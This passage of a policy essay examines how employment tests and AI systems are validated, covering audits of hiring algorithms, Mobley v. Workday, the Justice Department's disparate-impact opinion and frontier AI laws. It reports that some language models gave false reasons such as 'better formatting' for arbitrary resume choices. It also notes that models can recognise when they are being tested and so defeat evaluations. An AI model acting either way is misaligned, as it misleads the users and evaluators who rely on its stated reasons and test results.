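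But the companies chose these evaluators and could choose others next time, whereas an opposing expert in a lawsuit over an employment test doesn't need the employer's goodwill. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an invited reviewer can be independent, though the pressure on reviewers will be greater when a finding could stop a valuable release.

The companies also have more control over their secrets than an employer has in court. A judge can order an employer to show confidential data to the other side's expert, forbid the expert to pass it on, and read it before deciding what the public may see. Anthropic, which benefited from the secrecy, made the decision to redact METR's evidence. A regulator, or a second evaluator not chosen by the developer, could read the full version and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary.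 That would protect trade secrets about as well as the psychologist in the Detroit Edison case would have protected the test questions.

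## Automated hiring tools under the old rules

The *Uniform Guidelines* cover any selection procedure, whether it is a paper test or an algorithm that scores applicants. Hiring is therefore the one field where the rules for validating employment tests already apply to AI. So far, vendors and regulators have paid much more attention to adverse impact than to validity.

### What vendors advertised in 2019

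For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies in April 2019. The companies sold algorithmic assessments, such as games, questionnaires and recorded video interviews. Fifteen mentioned bias or legal compliance. Only five mentioned validation, and two of those merely claimed to have done it. Of the three companies that cited the four-fifths rule, only pymetrics described any validation, in one small case study.

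Vendors' websites don't show what they did privately or told their customers, but the Guidelines would lead one to expect this pattern. A vendor that keeps the ratio above 0.8 can tell customers that they will probably never need a validation study. Adjusting an algorithm until its ratios pass is much cheaper than following hundreds of employees for a year.

### The same applicant in two file formats

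Outsiders usually can't find out whether a vendor's scores predict job performance, but they can check whether a tool gives the same applicant the same score twice. If the scores differ, the tool is a poor basis for any decision, though even a perfectly consistent tool can measure something useless.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested the stability of scores from Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate people's personalities from their résumés or social media profiles. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text, although file format has nothing to do with personality. Both products also gave substantially different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, which the vendors treated as interchangeable. This second inconsistency is a little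 easier to excuse because the two documents contain different information.

Rhea and colleagues cite a common standard for reliability, the consistency of a test's scores. A correlation of 0.80 between repeated measurements is good enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. The reason is easy to calculate. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, and the employer passes the top half, then

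share of applicants who pass once and fail once = arccos(r)/π

The test result would reverse for 20% of applicants at a standard of 0.80, 14% at 0.90, and 10% even at the highest standard, 0.95.

An employer could refuse to act on unstable results, but this may also block correct decisions. In *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a language model assessed 216 invented interview answers. One version of the procedure withheld a recommendation unless three wordings of the same answer led to the same result. That rule blocked 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgments. The reference judgments came partly from AI, so they may have been wrong too.

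Humantic AI reported that Apple, PayPal and McKinsey used it, and Crystal claimed 90% of Fortune 500 companies as users. Neither company separated hiring from other uses, such as sales. Even a list of customers who used the tools for hiring would not count as evidence of validity under the Guidelines.

### Language models as résumé readers

Some employers now give résumés to general-purpose language models. In a study presented in 2026, Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how well nine models did this:

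1. They collected 186 job advertisements and had language models list the required and preferred qualifications in each.
2. The models wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements.
3. They then made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones.
4. Each model under test had to choose the better-qualified candidate of a pair or decline to choose.
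5. In other pairs, the candidates had the same qualifications but differed in signs of race and sex, such as names or awards. The right answer was to decline.

The table shows how often five of the models chose the better-qualified candidate. The ranges reflect résumés written by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
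| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

These percentages don't show how the models failed. On software engineering jobs, the small Llama model averaged 74% and the large one 72%. But the small model picked the weaker candidate in about 14% of pairs, while the large one did so in about 2% and made no choice in the rest of the pairs it failed. The large model is therefore much better for an employer that has a person review undecided cases.

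When two candidates were equally qualified, most models still picked one of them in more than 10% of pairs. Some gave false reasons for the choice, such as "better formatting" on a résumé that looked much like the other. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

Current models would probably do better, since all nine tested date from 2025 or earlier. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model picks people who do the job well. Castleman and colleagues call their measure criterion validity, although their criterion is a list of qualifications in an advertisement, not anyone's work. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed this test easily. If the advertisement asks for a diploma, a model that always prefers the applicant who has one gets every such pair right, even if diplomas are irrelevant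 to the job.

The study is still useful for checking whether a screener follows an employer's stated requirements, but the employer has to validate those requirements separately. The scores may also be too high, since the models' accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from an online forum.

There is still little evidence from actual hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 works on recruitment AI, and none established that a system could safely make final hiring decisions. Zhao and Wei chose the works to illustrate different approaches, so the count doesn't describe the whole field.

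### One vendor and 156 employers

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use concerns pymetrics, which published audit-AI, the toolkit that presented the 80% threshold as a legal requirement. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 through December 2022.

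Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'. On average it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and managers were unlikely to consider the rest.

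This design has a weakness like the one in Albemarle's study of experienced workers. The model learns what sets current employees apart, which may be what makes them good at the job or only what got them hired. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they couldn't tell which.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Across all positions combined, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The researchers then checked each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian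 applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% and 15%. Most applicants did not report their race, so the study probably missed some adverse impact.

Combining results across employers can hide large racial differences within each one. Suppose one employer's model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another's does the reverse. If each employer has the same number of applicants from each group, the combined ratio of selection rates is 1, although each model fails the four-fifths rule. Connecticut lost in *Teal* with a similar argument based on a balanced total.

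The study also found that the models tended to reject the same people. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The actual figure also exceeded chance for every number of applications when the study used each position's own rejection rate. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

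In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected by chance. At pymetrics, by contrast, different employers' models drew on the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. In 42 cases, more than one employer used the same model.

Two good tests should both reject someone who can't do the work, so agreement between models doesn't prove that they are wrong. The researchers couldn't measure the applicants' ability, but they ran 939 of them through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so the models didn't rate anyone as unsuitable for every job. The researchers also simulated people applying only for positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. These people needed about 25 applications to bring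 their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

### The same model in many places

A general-purpose AI model could make both problems worse. Pymetrics built hundreds of models, whereas an AI developer may sell copies of a single one.

Suppose three lenders each use AI to screen borrowers, and each system wrongly turns down 5% of those who would repay. If the errors are unrelated, all three lenders will turn down about one good borrower in 8,000. If the lenders use the same model in the same way, they will all turn down the same one in 20. Each lender sees a 5% error rate in both cases, so none of them can detect the difference from its own records. Switching vendors may not help, because different products are often built on the same underlying model.

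Only the developer, or someone with access to its records from many customers, can see the whole pattern. Bommasani and colleagues had this access under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over their findings, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring such access. A developer that wants to certify a widely used model should report results for separate deployments and study whether the model's failures repeatedly affect the same people.

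### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, in effect since July 2023, requires an annual bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare selection rates across groups, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

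The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so it covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually do very well in the audit. Stopping at the first step has a practical advantage, since an auditor can calculate ratios from existing records, while a validation study has to examine particular jobs. But applicants cannot learn from the published summary whether the tool predicts job performance.

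Even the ratios may be uninformative. City guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance's worked example appears to pool all the data. Pooling data this way made pymetrics look better than it did when each position was assessed separately.

Few employers seem to publish the required postings. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18, or about 5%. They called this "null compliance" because employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or uses no tool that the law covers.

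According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), another weakness is that the law puts every duty on employers and none on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The paper also cites a review of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day, but fines deter employers only if somebody looks for violations. In December 2025 the State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

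### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched lawsuit over AI screening, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in federal court in California in 2023. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He claims Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replies that it is only a vendor and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

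Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported him at that stage and cited its guidance on algorithms and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Lin reasoned that the same system had allegedly put them all at a disadvantage, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight.

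Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as HR Dive reported. Bussing thinks the order changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note that Workday would be liable under that law for its own conduct, not its customers' (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

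By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings in which Workday asked Lin to split up that group and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the applicants themselves reported the same results at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

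The court has therefore not decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact, let alone whether they are valid. The records may not be good enough to show whether the tools have a disparate impact by age. Workday says the data the applicants' lawyers obtained don't include ages, which are needed to calculate a selection rate for older applicants.

A ruling on the age claim might not address whether the tool is valid. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age, and the federal age law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age. The race claim is more likely to lead to a dispute over a validation study.

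### State laws

Several states have passed rules of their own. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and it treats bias testing as relevant evidence in lawsuits. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to disclose its use. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

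Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act places duties on both developers and employers. When Sharma and Molamohammadi described it, it was due to take effect in June 2026. It required impact assessments and notice to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes, but it did not define what information an assessment needs. This omission is serious because an employer can't assess a tool properly without knowing what to ask the vendor for.

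California's record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these for validation, because an employer that keeps its scores can later compare them with how the people it hired performed.

### Whether machine learning needs its own standards

In 2023 the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the main professional body for people who validate employment tests in the US, issued recommendations for AI-based assessments that match what the profession expects of any other test. It said that scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when a person retakes the assessment, and be fair. The content and scoring should be clearly related to the job, and developers should document their work well enough for someone else to audit it.

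In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) urged psychologists to apply their existing standards to AI. They complained that many AI tests came with little or no information about how developers built them. They also warned against calling a technology valid in general, since a video interview can measure many different traits and can measure them well or badly.

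Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles Be Met With Machine Learning*, reviewed the published research, including nearly 20 studies in leading journals, and concluded that machine learning can meet the existing standards. He reports that machine learning scores predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. The correction doubles the figure, so the correction deserves the scrutiny that psychologists eventually gave to the old estimate of 0.51. Some of the studies showed only that an algorithm could reproduce human hiring ratings, which is weak evidence that it predicts job performance unless somebody has validated the ratings.

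A model trained on biased ratings can learn the bias, and pymetrics found it hard to remove unequal results. Campion therefore goes too far when he writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias".

Machine learning probably needs some different validation methods. Content evidence depends on knowing what a test scores, but a game may record every mouse click and the time between clicks, and a job analysis won't show how fast a good accountant clicks. Campion himself asks whether there are better ways to demonstrate content validity for machine learning. A model can also use more variables than there are people in the data, so it may fit those people by luck and fail on new ones. Frequent retraining can quickly make a validation study out of date.

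These arguments justify additional checks, but not weaker requirements. A vendor should test its model on people whose data wasn't used to train it, and repeat the test after each significant change. Some checks are also much easier with AI. The nine language models compared thousands of nearly identical résumés, which no recruiter would do. But none of these methods replaces finding out how people perform after they are hired. Bommasani and colleagues had four years of scores from 156 employers and still couldn't determine whether the tools worked, because they had no record of how well the new employees did their jobs.

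## Who bears the burden of proof and what it costs

Nobody can tell from pymetrics' records whether its games picked good employees. Suppose a rejected applicant sues an employer whose games had an adverse impact, and neither side has evidence about job performance. The employer is in the wrong under the *Uniform Guidelines* because it hasn't validated the games. But it would almost certainly be in the right under the June 9, 2026, opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, because the Office presumes that a selection procedure is job-related unless it has no plausible link to the job. A game meant to measure planning ability has a plausible link to most office work.

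### The Justice Department's argument

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether disparate-impact law was constitutional as her agency applied it. In the opinion, the Office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes. A neutral rule doesn't violate that guarantee just because it affects one race more than another.

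The Office also argues that the threat of disparate-impact lawsuits pushes employers to consider race in hiring, because they can protect themselves by hiring from each group at similar rates. It says nearly every employer is under this pressure, since nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others. Because the government may not discriminate by race, the Office reasons, it may not push private employers to do so either.

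The Office did not conclude that Congress's statute is void. It applied a rule called constitutional avoidance, under which a lawyer who sees two possible readings of a law chooses the one that raises no constitutional problem. On the reading it chose, disparate-impact law is only a tool for detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. That reading puts three limits on liability:

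1. The employer needs to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas are presumed to be job-related.
2. The worker must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, with plausible facts at the start of the case and proof later.
3. The worker must identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking its cost into account.

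The diploma is a surprising item on that list, because Duke Power required one and lost. The Office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk that it had discriminated on purpose. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against it. The third limit is also weakly supported, because it relies partly on *Wards Cove*, and the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision.

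The Office also criticizes validation studies directly. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the documentation rules "incomprehensible" to a typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. Employers pay for a study, then pay again to argue in court about whether it was good enough. The Office thinks these costs discourage employers from trying new hiring methods and make racial balancing look cheaper.

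### What happened in New Haven

The Office's main example of this pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting company $100,000 to develop and run the exams. The company interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed them about their work before writing the questions.

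| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Impact ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.54 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59 |

The city had to promote from the top of each list. All ten candidates in line for lieutenant were white, and of the nine in line for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city's civil service board split two to two, so the results did not count and nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

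The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the race of the high scorers was intentional discrimination under Title VII. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios were not enough, because the city would have lost a disparate-impact case only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority saw no strong evidence of either. It did not decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional.

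Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt its exams. The written part counted for 60% of the score because a union contract required it, and nobody had studied whether that weight suited the job. She was right that this was a serious weakness. In 2011 an appeals court let Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, sue New Haven over the same weighting, so the city faced lawsuits from both sides.

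*Ricci* therefore supports the Office's claim that the pressure is real, as does the example of the state employment offices that scored applicants within racial groups in the 1980s. But *Ricci* also shows how validation can relieve the pressure. The consulting company had offered New Haven detailed evidence that the exams were valid, and the city did not take up the offer. If the city had obtained that evidence and had it reviewed before anyone saw the results, it could have fixed the weighting or defended the exams. The Office would instead relieve the pressure by removing the need to find out whether the exams worked.

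### The replies

On July 1, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Office relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and passes over how the majority reconciled the statute's two parts. They also object that the Office offers no evidence that the long-established reading makes employers decide by race.

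The last complaint is a little too strong, given New Haven, but the Office has no figures on how often this happens. A few bad examples can justify guarding against racial balancing, as Congress did when it banned adjusting scores by race, but they are a weak reason to excuse every employer from checking its tests.

The former officials add that disparate-impact law is one of the few protections against untested AI in hiring. *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026), from the National Women's Law Center (NWLC), an advocacy group, argues that removing a useless requirement also helps people outside the group that sued. For example, a credit check unrelated to the job also keeps out capable white men with unpaid student loans.

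Psychologists defend validation for a different reason. In SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology strongly opposes rescinding the Guidelines and says that well-designed, validated procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. It cites the 2022 paper by Sackett and three colleagues that cut the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests. That paper is about correlations, and turning a correlation into productivity takes further assumptions. The standard formula is

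gain over random hiring = r × z̄ × s

where r is the test's validity, z̄ is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and s is how much more a worker produces for each standard deviation of better performance. Take a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, the best single predictor in the 2022 paper.

| Share of applicants hired | Gain if s is 20% | Gain if s is 40% |
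|---|---|---|
| Half | 7% | 13% |
| One in ten | 15% | 29% |

To reach 50% with this interview, an employer would have to hire fewer than one applicant in 250, even if s were 40%. Few employers would otherwise hire at random, so the real improvement would usually be smaller. The gain comes from using a good test, so a validation study produces it only when the results change what the employer does, for example if the employer drops a test that doesn't work.

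### What validation costs and what it changes

Good figures for the cost of validation are scarce. New Haven's $100,000 comes to about $850 per candidate, but that also covered writing and running the exams. The EEOC estimates that employers spend about $273 million a year on a different duty, filing annual reports on the race and sex of their workforces.

Most of the cost of a validation study is fixed, so it burdens small employers most. A company with 15 clerks can't spread the cost the way a police department with 20,000 applicants can, and it has too few clerks for a useful criterion study. For such a company, a strict duty to validate can amount to a ban on any test with an adverse impact.

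The duty seems to have changed what large public employers do. Duke Power did no study in 1965. By 1979 New York City was surveying thousands of officers before writing a police exam, and New Haven's consultants did similar work in 2003. Some cities might have done this without the law, but most probably would not have. By contrast, most of the private hiring-software vendors that Raghavan and colleagues examined in 2019 advertised fairness without mentioning validation.

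That also weakens the complaint that the Guidelines discourage new methods. By 2022, pymetrics had sold video games as hiring tests to 156 employers while the Guidelines were in force. A company that balances its selection rates can try almost any method. The Guidelines probably do discourage new methods that have an adverse impact and no supporting evidence, which is what their drafters intended.

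Employers may now be checking for bias less often. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that labor economists had seen fewer new clients for broad bias audits in recent years, but that a lawyer who advises employers had not seen a major shift. These are impressions from people who sell such services, and they concern audits of unequal outcomes more than validation.

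### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Federal enforcement had largely ended before the opinion appeared. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC did so, according to the National Law Review.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. Its interim rule took effect on July 31, as the law firm NT Lakis reported, and was open to comments for 60 days. But OPM kept the requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. So the government still holds its own hiring to a stricter standard than the Justice Department thinks it may impose on private companies.

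The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agency planned to rescind the validation rules by a final action in November, effective in January 2027. Ending the record-keeping duties requires a separate proposal and a public comment period. Law360 reported that the EEOC sent the White House a rescission for review in October. That month the agency also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Office of Legal Counsel had criticized the agency's advice on background checks in its opinion. No final rule on the Guidelines had been reported by early December.

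The 1991 statute remains in force. An employer whose test has a disparate impact must still convince a judge that the test is job-related, and rejected applicants can still sue. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reports that New York and New Jersey recently expanded disparate-impact liability under their own laws, and that Illinois and Maryland have written it into statute.

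Rescission could therefore leave a cautious employer worse off. The employer would still have to prove job-relatedness but would no longer have an official account of how to do that. Judges may keep consulting the old rules because decades of decisions are based on them, or they may rely more on each side's experts. The opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, so it wouldn't affect the age claim against Workday even if courts adopted the Office's reading.

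### Rules that stood still while the science moved

The Guidelines need revision because they are still tied to the testing standards that psychologists published in 1974. The profession replaced those standards in 1985, 1999 and 2014, but the agencies never updated the Guidelines to match.

The newer standards follow Messick's view of validity as a single argument, while the Guidelines still have separate rules for three kinds of study. Psychologists also came to accept much more evidence from other workplaces than the Guidelines allow. An employer could follow its psychologists' best advice and still produce a study that the agencies considered incomplete. The drafters promised to accept new kinds of evidence, but that promise had little effect alongside pages of specific requirements.

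Updating the Guidelines to match the profession's views would not always have improved them. If the agencies had rewritten them in 1998, they might have replaced stricter rules with ones based on the inflated validity estimate for cognitive ability tests that the profession accepted until 2022.

AI tests go out of date much faster than aptitude tests. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT. A law that required developers to pass it would have held them to a useless test, and a law that named a replacement would probably have the same problem within two years. Legislators would do better to write the lasting requirements into the statute, such as what a developer has to show, to whom, and which records it must keep, and to list the tests in a separate document that expires unless someone revises it. Some of the people who revise it should be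 independent of developers, who would benefit from easy tests.

### What frontier developers have to prove

European, Californian and New York laws all deal with the most powerful general-purpose models, and mainly with severe harms such as help making weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

| Law | What the developer must justify before release | What it must disclose | What it mostly decides for itself |
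|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | To the regulator, why it considers the model's severe risks acceptable | Serious incidents, and technical documents if the regulator asks | How much risk is acceptable |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Nothing | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Its risk thresholds and safeguards |
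| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Its safety procedures, which it must publish |

The EU comes closest to requiring proof. The AI Act obliges developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test them with state-of-the-art methods and to reduce the risks they find. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, tests should also be rigorous enough that their results hold outside the test, which is close to requiring validation. Signatories must also describe the conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. But they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and don't have to wait for the regulator to agree. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

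The Act is stricter about AI used for hiring. A provider must establish that such a system meets requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight before selling it, although in most cases the provider does the assessment itself. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

California's law, as enacted in September 2025, mostly requires developers to describe what they do. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. It also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This resembles the Justice Department's default for hiring tests, because the state has to prove a statement false and the developer doesn't have to prove it true beforehand. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create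 an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

None of the three laws requires a developer to prove an ordinary claim about behavior, such as that its coding agent won't delete files without permission. U.S. advertising law comes closer, because it requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company making the claim, but a company can avoid that burden by promising nothing specific.

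### Whether to require proof before release

If the Guidelines' default applied to AI, a developer would have to show that a system was safe enough for a given use before releasing it for that use. Under the Justice Department's default, the developer could release any system with a plausible purpose, and anyone who objected would have to prove it was dangerous.

The case for requiring proof is stronger for AI than for hiring. The developer has the model, the training records and the test results, while an injured customer may have only a chat log. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a single unproven release can do as much harm as thousands of bad hires. The cost of proof is also easier to spread, since a $10 million study of a model with 100 million users comes to ten cents per user. The evidence will often be inconclusive, as it is in employment cases, and that doubt should count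 against the developer, because it chose to release the system and profits from it, while the people the system might harm often had no say.

The best argument against placing a legal burden of proof on developers is that the tests may not be good enough to meet it. Models can recognize when they are being tested, and tests with the same name often give conflicting results. Some claims are also practically impossible to prove by testing. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10 million uses would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. A legal duty would then reward the developers best at producing paperwork, which would favor the largest companies. It would also delay useful systems, including some that are safer than the models people already use.

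Suppose a share p of models have a serious fault that would cause harm H, and a study catches a share d of them. The study also wrongly holds back a share f of sound models, at a cost of B each, and it costs C in testing and delay for every model. Requiring the study does more good than harm if

p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × B

If one model in 20 has a fault that would do $2 billion of damage and the study catches 60% of such faults, the benefit averages $60 million per model. If the study also holds back 10% of sound models at a cost of $200 million each, and costs $20 million per model to run, the total cost averages $39 million per model, so requiring the study is worthwhile. But if the study catches only 20% of the faults, perhaps because the models detect that they are being tested, the benefit falls to $20 million, which is less than the cost.

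These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for demanding proof depends on how valid the tests are. The case against demanding it is strongest for broad promises that a model is safe for everything, because no existing test supports those. It is much weaker for a narrow claim about one deployment, which a developer can test in realistic conditions. It is also weak when the possible harm is so large that even a study that misses most faults is worth its cost. If the fault in the example would do $20 billion of damage, the study would be worth requiring even if it caught only one fault in 20.

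A law could follow that pattern by putting the burden of persuasion on developers for specific claims that customers rely on and for a short list of catastrophic harms. When testing can't settle the question, the developer could still meet the burden by limiting what the system can do, for example by giving a coding agent only a copy of the customer's files.
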